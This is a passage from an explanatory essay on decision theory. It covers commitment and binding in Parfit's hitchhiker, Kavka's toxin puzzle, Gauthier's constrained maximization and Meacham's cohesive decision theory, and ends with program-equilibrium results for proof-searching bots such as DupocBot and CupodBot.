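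Abram Demski defends the recommendation in a comment on the critique. Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge a policy by its expected utility under the resulting probabilities. In the Bomb case, nearly every agent who would take Right sees a bomb and loses $100, while agents who would take Left almost never see one.

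MacAskill answers that a person should not act on outdated beliefs. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. You should order hummus. Demski replies that an updateless agent would do the same, since the best policy to choose in advance is to order whichever you turn out to prefer. Following the best policy differs from updating only when a predictor's forecast depends on how the agent would respond to what it sees. This reply answers the sandwich example, but it does not show that someone looking at a bomb should care about agents who see an empty box.

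Other defenders, as in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), argue that the agent and the simulation depend on the same decision procedure, so it makes no sense to hold the prediction fixed while imagining a different choice. MacAskill would reply that the bomb is already there when the agent chooses.

Another commenter on the critique points out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, an agent can adopt the policy of taking Left when it sees no bomb there and Right when it sees one. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the predictor leaves out the bomb and the agent pays nothing. The agent sees a bomb only if the predictor has made an error, and then it pays $100 and lives. Updateless decision theory also recommends this policy, so the conflict disappears. The two sides disagree only if the simulated agent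 also saw a bomb. In that case the forecast depends on what the agent does when it sees a bomb, just as the full-box rule depends on what the agent does when it sees the million.

Even in that version, the recommendation holds only if the agent is nearly certain that the predictor is accurate. Suppose an agent values its life at $10 million and, before looking, thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the predictor merely guesses. A guessing predictor would place the bomb half the time whatever the agent's policy, so always taking Left would carry a 1 in 2,000 risk of death. The expected loss would be $5,000, far more than the $100 it costs to take Right. An updateless agent with these doubts would therefore plan to take Right on seeing a bomb. MacAskill's case excludes such doubts by stipulation, but few real agents could rule them out.

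MacAskill does not deny that taking Left might be a good policy. A causal decision theorist can approve of the disposition to take Left and still condemn the act of taking it when it contains the bomb, just as they can with one-boxing in the original Newcomb problem.

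## Whether a commitment made in advance binds

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in a desert with no money on you. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city only if you are going to pay $1,000 when you get there. Nobody can make you pay on arrival. The driver takes you, and you are now at a cash machine.

Paying would cost the traveller $1,000 and could not affect a journey that is already over. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend keeping the money, just as they recommend taking both boxes when the agent can see the million. But if the driver correctly predicts that a traveller would keep the money, that traveller never leaves the desert. Such a traveller would like to have committed to paying, but whether that would help depends on what the commitment consists of.

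### Four things called commitment

One kind of commitment is an external device that removes an option or penalizes it. Ulysses used one when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. In the desert, you could sign a contract under which refusing to pay costs you $5,000. Paying is then the cheaper option at the cash machine, so every decision theory recommends it.

A resolution is a decision about what to do later. It doesn't change your options or their payoffs, and you can reconsider it any time before you act.

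A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, such as honesty. A person's dispositions come from upbringing and habit, and a program's come from its code. You can have an honest disposition without ever resolving to pay anyone.

Finally, if you are deterministic, the past and the laws of nature already fix what you will do at the cash machine. This could be called a commitment, but in that sense a traveller who will refuse to pay is as committed as one who will pay. It can't guide your choice, because you normally find out what you were going to do by choosing.

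If the driver predicts accurately, whether you get the ride depends only on whether you will pay. A contract, a resolution or an honest character helps because it makes you more likely to pay, or because the driver can take it as evidence that you will. You won't get the ride if you resolve to pay but will change your mind at the cash machine, while someone who will pay on impulse gets it without resolving to.

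Philosophers usually use "binding" to mean something stronger than a resolution. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. An agent that has bound itself to pay at the cash machine therefore pays without making any decision there.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes binding from willpower. An agent that can bind itself, in the sense relevant to his argument, has extra options that each lead directly to the result of some plan, while an agent with willpower has no extra options but always carries out its plans. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory. The agent would carry out a plan that agrees with its theory even without willpower, and it can't carry out a plan that conflicts with the theory without violating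 the theory.

### An argument for keeping commitments

The case for paying at the cash machine has four premises:

1. Before the driver makes the forecast, you do better if you are committed to paying.
2. You can commit yourself simply by deciding to pay.
3. The driver can tell that you have done so.
4. At the cash machine, your earlier decision gives you a reason to pay.

If all of them are true, a rational traveller decides to pay, gets the ride, and still acts rationally when handing over the money.

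Few people dispute that committing is worthwhile in this case. Suppose you value your life at $1 million and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Being someone who pays then has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, while being someone who refuses has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A causal decision theorist can agree if the commitment comes early enough to influence the driver's prediction. Schwarz calls the same point uncontroversial for Newcomb's problem.

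A commitment is less clearly worth making when it has to cover situations the agent does not yet know about. Schwarz describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, so a committed one-boxer leaves with $1,000 and a two-boxer with $1,001,000. If the forecasts are perfect, committing to one-boxing gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge game. The commitment therefore raises the agent's expected winnings only if the agent is at least slightly more likely to face the original problem than the Revenge game.

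A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that this condition is easy to meet, because people judge one another's character every day before deciding whom to trust, while demons who reward untrustworthy people are rare. Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, morality and their reputation, so the everyday cases may not be like Newcomb's problem. The commenter is probably right about which predictors are more common, but then the value of a general commitment depends on which predictors exist, and an agent in other surroundings might do better with a different one.

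### Deciding to drink a toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) raises a problem for the premise that deciding is enough. An eccentric billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you pass, the money is in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

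You would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars, but you do not need to be ill to earn it. If you plan to collect the money and not drink, you do not intend to drink. The same is true if you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow. An external arrangement would solve the problem, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you didn't drink. But the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting, so you have to rely on a resolution.

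Kavka concludes that you cannot form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, not a command you could simply give yourself at midnight. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. Kavka compares intentions to beliefs, which nobody can adopt just because they would be useful.

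It is difficult to form the intention to drink because you can predict tonight that you will not do it. By tomorrow afternoon the money will either have arrived or not, drinking will make no difference to that, and you will notice this. Someone who did not look so far ahead might form the intention easily and win the million.

The same is true of resolutions in general. To count on a resolution, you have to predict that you will keep it. Suppose you take such pride in your word that you would keep a resolution if you had trusted it, but not otherwise. "I will keep it" and "I will break it" are then both fixed points, since each stays true once you have taken it into account, and confidence is enough to make the resolution effective. Kavka allows that promising yourself to drink could help if you were like this. But if you will decide afresh by comparing consequences, your only true forecast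 is that you will not drink, however often you repeat the resolution.

A predictor's view of you can differ from your own. In the desert, you might doubt that you would keep a promise to pay and still be someone who will, and a driver who knows you better than you do will stop for you. In the toxin puzzle, discovering the next day that you are willing to drink would come too late, because the scanner checks for an intention at midnight. Kavka also rules out treating drinking as evidence that you won the money, by stipulating that either you are the first person to receive the offer or past winners drank less often than past losers. If the scanner instead predicted whether you would drink, the puzzle would have the same structure as the hitchhiker case, with a day's illness in place of the $1,000 payment.

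The third premise, that the driver can tell whether you would pay, matters less when the ride is worth far more to you than the $1,000 payment. Suppose the driver stops for 60% of travellers who would pay and, by mistake, for 40% of those who would not. If the ride is worth $1 million to you, your expected gain is 0.6 × $999,000 = $599,400 if you would pay and 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000 if you would not. If the ride is worth only $1,500, the figures are 0.6 × $500 = $300 and 0.4 × $1,500 = $600, so you would do better as someone who would not pay.

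The remaining claim is that the earlier decision gives you a reason to carry it out later. Kavka denies this in the toxin case. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, argues that a decision can change what an agent prefers to do. A resolute traveller who has planned to pay prefers paying to keeping the money, even though they would rather have an extra $1,000 if nothing else mattered. Such a person never acts against their preferences at the time of choice. McClennen acknowledges that most writers have thought it irrational for preferences to shift with context in this way, but replies that such preferences can be useful and are therefore rational.

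In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh proposes that a rational agent who would benefit from being able to give an assurance should change its aims, so that it cares more about keeping its word than about what it originally wanted. Keeping its word then serves its new aim. MacIntosh answers the complaint that this is bad faith by arguing that theories which forbid this change of aims end in contradiction.

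Both proposals explain why the traveller pays without feeling irrational. But both require the agent to acquire a preference because it would be useful. This may be no easier than acquiring an intention because it would be useful, which Kavka's drinker cannot do.

### Agents that cannot bind themselves

An agent may need to bind itself even when nobody is predicting its choices. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is worth 1/4, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10.

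Suppose Eve's decision about one piece doesn't affect her later decisions. If she will take only finitely many other pieces, one more will do no harm. If she will take infinitely many others, she will lose the Garden anyway and might as well have the extra piece. She therefore takes every piece and ends with a payoff of 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take the first ten pieces and no more, she would get 1,023/1,024 of the apple and stay in the Garden.

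A plan that Eve can revise does not help her. Suppose she resolves to stop after a million pieces. When Satan offers the next one, taking it is still better, and she knows this from the start. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom advises on one piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others and so should recommend taking piece 37. An adviser who followed evidential decision theory might recommend refusing it, because doing so would be evidence that similar advisers do the same. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

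Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that each of Eve's choices is rational and that she suffers only because she cannot bind herself. They do allow for weaker kinds of self-control, holding that an agent is irrational if it can form an intention that would make a good result more likely but fails to do so. But Eve's self-control would have to be perfect. If she had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing and taking the piece at each later decision, she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

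*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the same cases, points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Such vulnerability is usually a sign of incoherent preferences, but Eve's preferences have no obvious fault.

Meacham generalises this defence of Eve's rationality into what he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He shows that the principle would affect several other disputes.

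With transparent boxes, an evidential agent ends up with $1,000 because it takes both boxes once it has seen inside them. If it could bind itself beforehand, it would commit to one-boxing and get the million, so under the Binding Principle its poor result would be no objection to evidential decision theory. A causal agent would still end up with $1,000 even if it could bind itself, provided the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born. Nothing the agent did could influence that forecast, so it would see no point in binding itself.

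Another of Meacham's cases, taken from Arntzenius, poses a problem for evidential decision theory. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox whether it hears that it will win or that it will lose, since a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet costs $1 instead of $2. It therefore always bets on the weaker team and expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and expects to win $7. An evidential agent that could bind itself before the announcements would also bet on the Yankees, so this failure would be excusable under the Binding Principle too.

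The principle would also excuse causal decision theory in a longer version of Death in Damascus. The man starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and jackals will eat him if he is not in a city by nightfall, five hours from now. As he walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back. He wanders in the desert for four hours. He could have foreseen this, and would have bound himself to going to either city if he could.

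Meacham rejects the Binding Principle. He argues that giving the agent the option to bind itself changes the problem, so the fact that Eve would do well if she could bind herself does not excuse the advice she gets when she cannot. Knowing everything would also be useful, but nobody concludes that a theory may give bad advice to agents who do not know everything. He accepts the weaker claim that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding.

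The weaker claim does not help causal or evidential decision theory, because Meacham can construct a rule that avoids these results. His "cohesive decision theory" tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. It ranks complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, by

value of strategy S = sum over all possibilities w of c₀(w, given S) × u₀(w),

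where c₀ and u₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to the problem it now faces. On this rule Eve may stop after some finite number of pieces, and an evidential agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million.

Under cohesive decision theory, the agent needs neither willpower nor a prior plan. But the theory can go wrong when the agent expects to depart from it later. Meacham describes an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Evidential decision theory takes into account her belief that she will drink, and recommends staying home.

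### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that self-interested agents have reason to keep agreements even when they would gain more by breaking them. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, as long as the arrangement is fair and leaves it better off than if everyone acted separately. Otherwise, it behaves like a straightforward maximizer. McClennen notes that both may play tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, but only the constrained maximizer will cooperate with another of its kind in the last round.

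One argument for straightforward maximization is that it does at least as well as constrained maximization whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a straightforward maximizer gets 5 and a constrained one gets 3 if the other player is going to cooperate, and both get 1 if the other player is going to defect. Gauthier replies that this argument treats the other player's move as fixed, when the move should depend on what that player sees. If everyone's disposition is transparent, constrained maximizers cooperate with one another and get 3, but they will not cooperate with a straightforward maximizer, who gets 1. McClennen says the constrained maximizer gains from having better opportunities to choose rather than from the choices themselves.

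People are not transparent, so Gauthier assumed only that they are translucent, which means that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes make mistakes. His argument uses three probabilities:

- p is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the probability that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the constrained maximizer cooperates by mistake and the other takes advantage.
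- r is the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population.

In all other meetings, both players defect and get 1. A constrained maximizer gains 2 points from each successful cooperation and loses 1 point from each mistake, while a straightforward maximizer gains 4 points from each victim. Their expected payoffs are

constrained: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 4rq

The constrained maximizer does better if p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/2r. In general, if T, R, P and S are the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone, the condition is

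p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/[r(R − P)].

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.7 points and straightforward ones 1.4. If mistakes become twice as common, so that q is 0.4, the averages are 1.6 and 1.8, and constraint no longer pays. The threshold also rises steeply as constrained maximizers become rarer:

| Constrained maximizers in the population | p/q must exceed |
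|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6.5 |
| 1% | 51.5 |

So the argument works best where most people are already disposed to cooperate, and it gives the first few cooperators little reason to start. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but still finds it defective as an account of rational choice. Franssen argues that it applies only to a single actor who enters a population of people who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally.

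According to *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, perfect transparency, in which each player can completely identify the other's decision procedure, is logically inconsistent. Matching Pennies suggests why, since no pair of moves is possible if each player foresees the other's move and plays to win. The paper's model of partial transparency is consistent, and its players cooperate conditionally. Gauthier's turn to translucency may therefore have been needed for consistency as well as realism.

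### Acting on a disposition that was worth having

Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit rejects this in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. In his example, two people who can read each other's characters live on a desert island. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to a threat, whatever the consequences. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the threat-ignorer hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer had good reason to acquire the disposition, but acting on it now would get them both killed.

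Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse the coconut and die, but later revised his principle. Parfit examines the revision and a further one that Gauthier could have adopted. The last column shows how each principle applies to the hitchhiker.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | Coconut | Hitchhiker at the cash machine |
|---|---|---|
| the agent had good reason to think that acquiring it would be beneficial | Refuse and die | Pay |
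| the agent still has reason to think that acquiring it made life go better overall | Hand it over, unless the disposition once saved the agent's life | Pay |
| the agent has reason to think that having it is beneficial now | Hand it over | Keep the money |

Parfit added the exception in the middle row. If the threat-ignorer would have died long ago without the disposition, acquiring it was beneficial overall, and the principle still requires refusing the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The principle in the last row avoids that result, but it gives up what Gauthier wanted to defend. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but it may no longer help them when the time comes to keep it.

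Parfit himself thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He supports this with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, even though, as a side effect, the man irrationally burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

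This is convincing about the drug, because the robber responds to the man's state and not to the manuscripts. It is less clear that the hitchhiker's payment is only a side effect. The driver forecasts the payment itself, so a traveller could not get a ride from an infallible driver without going on to pay. A functional decision theorist would say that the same procedure determines both the forecast and the payment. Parfit could answer that the payment still does the traveller no good. The coconut case is harder for Gauthier than the hitchhiker case, because the threat-ignorer's disposition has already failed to prevent the threat, much as the agent in the Bomb case already sees the bomb.

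Gauthier's later theory of 1994 is meant to let agents keep promises without carrying out disastrous threats. MacIntosh explains that an agent may now carry out an intention only if it still expects to end up better off than if it had never formed the intention. The hitchhiker passes this test, since paying $1,000 is better than dying in the desert. Kavka's drinker may also drink, because getting the million dollars and being ill for a day is better than never getting the money. A country that has threatened nuclear retaliation fails the test if the enemy attacks anyway, so it may neither retaliate nor sincerely threaten to.

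MacIntosh points out that the test also forbids some attractive promises. Suppose another player will cooperate first with 80% probability if you commit to cooperating second, whatever they do. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating alone, the commitment has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 1 for mutual defection. But one time in five you would have to cooperate after the other player had defected, which would leave you worse off than if you had never made the commitment, so Gauthier's later theory rules it out.

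MacIntosh's main objection applies to both of Gauthier's theories. An agent adopts a cooperative disposition because this serves its desires, and adopting it leaves those desires unchanged. Once the other party has acted, the cooperative disposition no longer serves them, and a disposition to defect does. By this reasoning, the traveller should become someone who does not pay on reaching the cash machine, and a driver who can foresee this will not stop. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem, and it is the reason for proposing that agents change their aims as well.

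In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel questions whether constraint is always the better policy, even among transparent agents. In his example, three people face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, and Level is a straightforward maximizer who defects. Row and Column still cooperate, because this gives Row 3 points and universal defection would give 2. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column could expect only 1 point from cooperating alone and would defect too, so Row does better by being constrained. But defecting gives each player more points whatever the others do, so Level does better by being straightforward as long as the other two cooperate. The example is a counterexample to Gauthier's claim that cooperation would yield no benefits unless people excluded straightforward maximizers.

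Sobel also notices that Gauthier has each agent choose a disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. But when agents can read one another, each agent's disposition may depend on the others', and then no agent can work out the best disposition this way.

More generally, Sobel denies that the benefits of having a preference make it rational. Someone might be sure that only people who do not want wealth get it. That person would have a reason to stop wanting wealth if they could, but they could still rationally want it for what it is and what it makes possible.

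### Commitment without an earlier act

An updateless agent pays at the cash machine even if it never resolved to do so in the desert or thought about what it would do, because paying is part of the best policy as judged from before the driver's forecast. It also avoids the reversion problem, because it does not use the fact that it has already had the ride to choose a new policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe updateless decision theory as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to do, which is very close to Meacham's cohesive rule.

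Updatelessness changes what an agent has to predict about itself. Eve could not trust a plan to stop after a million pieces because she knew she would reconsider it. An updateless Eve would also reconsider, but each time she would ask which complete plan is best as judged from the start, and taking every piece is not the best plan. She has to foresee that she will keep asking this question. This does not explain why she should ask it once another piece is in front of her and taking it would do no harm.

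*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to avoid that dispute by giving up the claim that paying is rational. LessWrong is an online forum where people have worked out much of updateless and functional decision theory. In the post's opening example, a blackmailer demands $100 to keep a secret, but makes the threat only after predicting that you will pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing if you can. The post proposes one general commitment, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Commitment theory would then cover how people should make their future selves act irrationally, leaving decision theory to cover which choices are rational.

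People who made the great commitment would pay the driver, and most philosophers could accept their reasons for making it. But the proposal again raises the question of whether deciding to commit is enough to bind someone. Being committed to drink Kavka's toxin would be extremely useful, but that doesn't make the intention any easier to form. The post answers that people do influence their future selves, as when someone decides at night to get up early and does. This shows that some resolutions work, but the post accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep one as demanding as the Bomb case requires.

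An actual commitment also has a date. If you make the great commitment on Tuesday, it cannot influence a forecast made on Monday, so a causal agent would have no reason to let it cover that forecast. An updateless agent would let it cover Monday's forecast too. According to the post, the difference hardly matters for people, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell one kind of agent from the other. This seems right about people, but it might not hold for a program if someone kept a copy of its earlier version.

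The post's author thinks this framing fails because one cannot explain why the commitment is worth keeping without taking a view on which possibilities are real. A commenter worried instead that the framing concedes too much. If paying leaves people better off, the commenter would prefer an account of rationality on which they can always do what is rational.

Whether the commitment is actual or imagined, the agent has to work out what an earlier self would have chosen. This is easy for the hitchhiker, because any earlier self for whom the driver's forecast was not yet settled would have chosen the same thing. One commenter on the post suggests that, as a general rule, the agent should imagine committing just before its first sign that it would face the problem.

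The choice of standpoint matters more in Dai's coin example, where the agent has seen heads and may pay $100 because it would have received $10,000 on tails. If tails has probability t from the earlier standpoint, paying is the better policy only if 10,000t > 100(1 − t), that is, when t is above about 1%. With a fair coin, paying is therefore better when judged from before the toss, but not from after it. If the "coin" is a fact of arithmetic, such as whether some distant digit of π is even, an agent that could do the calculation would never have given the other result any probability. The agent would have to set aside a piece of mathematics as well as an observation to reach a standpoint from which paying is best.

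Meacham considers which initial probabilities his rule should use. The agent's first actual probabilities would be an arbitrary choice, since a newborn's opinions are not especially wise. He prefers something like the probabilities the agent ought to have with no evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set. For agents who do not know their initial probabilities, he gives a version that averages over the candidates, weighted by how likely the agent now thinks each one is. Such an agent has to estimate what its initial probabilities were, and two agents with the same evidence about the world could act differently because their estimates differ.

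Meacham answers the objection that people should act on their current probabilities by saying that it assumes the standard theory is correct. His rule does use what the agent has learned, because a strategy assigns different acts to different states of knowledge. The agent uses its initial probabilities only to compare strategies. This is a fair answer to the charge that the rule ignores evidence, but the agent still needs those initial probabilities. To know whether to be a one-boxer, it has to decide how likely it was, before it met any predictor, to face Newcomb's problem rather than Newcomb's Revenge.

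## Commitments that others can read in the agent's code

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has to predict whether the traveller will pay. If the traveller were a program, the driver could read its code and work out what it would do at the cash machine. An agent whose decision procedure others can read is a transparent agent. Its code could serve as its commitment, provided that others can tell what the code will do and that the agent cannot replace it after they have read it.

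### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the usual model in 2004. Two players each submit a program without seeing the other's. Each program receives the other's text as input and returns a move, and the players get the payoffs for those two moves. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would have gained by submitting a different one, given the other player's program.

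Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who switched to any other program would still face defection. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium in this model, alongside better ones.

The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Howard and McAfee had each described such a program before Tennenholtz did. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 points each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 1.

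As with Gauthier's transparent agents, a player cannot treat the other's move as fixed, because that move depends on the text the player submits. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning, because the players submit their programs before either one runs. A player who expects the other to submit CliqueBot should submit it too.

CliqueBots cooperate only if the players have agreed on the program's exact text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with an added comment, even though comments don't affect what a program does. It also defects against a translation of itself into another programming language. A player could give CliqueBot a list of approved programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would then have to work out in advance which programs to trust.

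### A program that looks for a proof

A more flexible program would work out what its opponent is going to do. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version with a limit on the length of the proof. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and it is also known as DupocBot:

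```
for every text of at most k characters:
    if the text proves that the opponent cooperates with this program, cooperate
if no text does, defect
```

If the proof-length limit k is large, DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a proof that the program will cooperate. It defects against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system does not prove falsehoods and so there is no such proof to find. With k = 10, no proof would fit and DupocBot would defect against everyone. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is ample for proving what a one-line program does.

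The outcome is harder to predict when two DupocBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require proving that the other can prove the same about it, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the programs would reach the end of their search without finding a proof and defect.

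Both programs cooperate. Leaving aside the length limit, Barasz and colleagues prove this for two such programs whose texts may differ. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program's code implies that if B is provable, then A is true. The second program's code implies that if A is provable, then B is true.
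2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable, and so is B.
3. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates, so A and B are both true.

PA can carry out these steps, so it proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. The programs find the proofs and cooperate. Neither program has to run the other or repeat its search, so the regress never starts.

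With a length limit, the proof must also fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem that gives one fixed-length proof covering every k above some threshold. Applying that proof to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k, so the proof fits once k is large enough.

No program does better against DupocBot than DupocBot itself. To get 5 points, a player would have to defect while DupocBot cooperates, but DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too, so any other program gets 3 at best. Two DupocBots are therefore a program equilibrium, like two CliqueBots, but DupocBot also cooperates with versions of itself that have different source code. Barasz and colleagues show that, in the model without a length limit, two such programs can cooperate even if they use different axioms, as long as their proof systems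 share a suitable core.

Checking every text of up to k characters would take impossibly long for any useful k. Critch and colleagues answer that their result holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs begin with the proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues also note that Caspar Oesterheld has designed programs that cooperate by simulating each other, which Oesterheld argues takes less computation.

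The programs don't have to be deterministic either. A randomized version of DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two of these programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

### Small changes in the rule

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument that shows two DupocBots cooperate. If it is provable that both defect, each finds the proof and defects. By Löb's theorem, it follows that their mutual defection is provable, so both defect.

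The outcome depends on the kind of proof a program acts on. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, so a proof of defection would have no effect on it. Critch and colleagues conclude that when organizations open their rules to one another, mutual inspection can be enough to start cooperation if each is ready to cooperate once it knows that the other will. Inspection may instead lead both to defect if they cooperate only because neither can tell what the other will do.

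DupocBot gets 3 points against a program that always cooperates, when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. For this test, PrudentBot needs the additional axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone cannot prove that some opponents' proof searches would fail.

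Other programs look for proofs of conditionals. One of Critch and colleagues' designs cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, although they seem to be in a stand-off. Another design, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but it defects.

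*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, proves that for large k DIMCID defects against every program. If it is provable that DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is also provable, because its first half is provably false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem DIMCID provably defects. The implication it relies on is a spurious counterfactual, like the one in the five-and-ten problem. The cooperative design avoids this problem because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate, much as the chicken rule would.

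### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and that CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. CupodBot is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, which suggests an argument from symmetry. This argument was difficult to make because the proof system might not treat the two words alike.

Duclaux and colleagues remove the difficulty by using a system S, which consists of PA and two extra symbols, one for each move. A further axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two move symbols throughout a proof in S produces another valid proof of the same length.

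DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the programs and the moves turns each statement into the other, so with the same limit k, both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates. S proves no falsehoods, so both searches fail for every k. DupocBot then defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default, so both statements are true, although neither can be proved within the limit.

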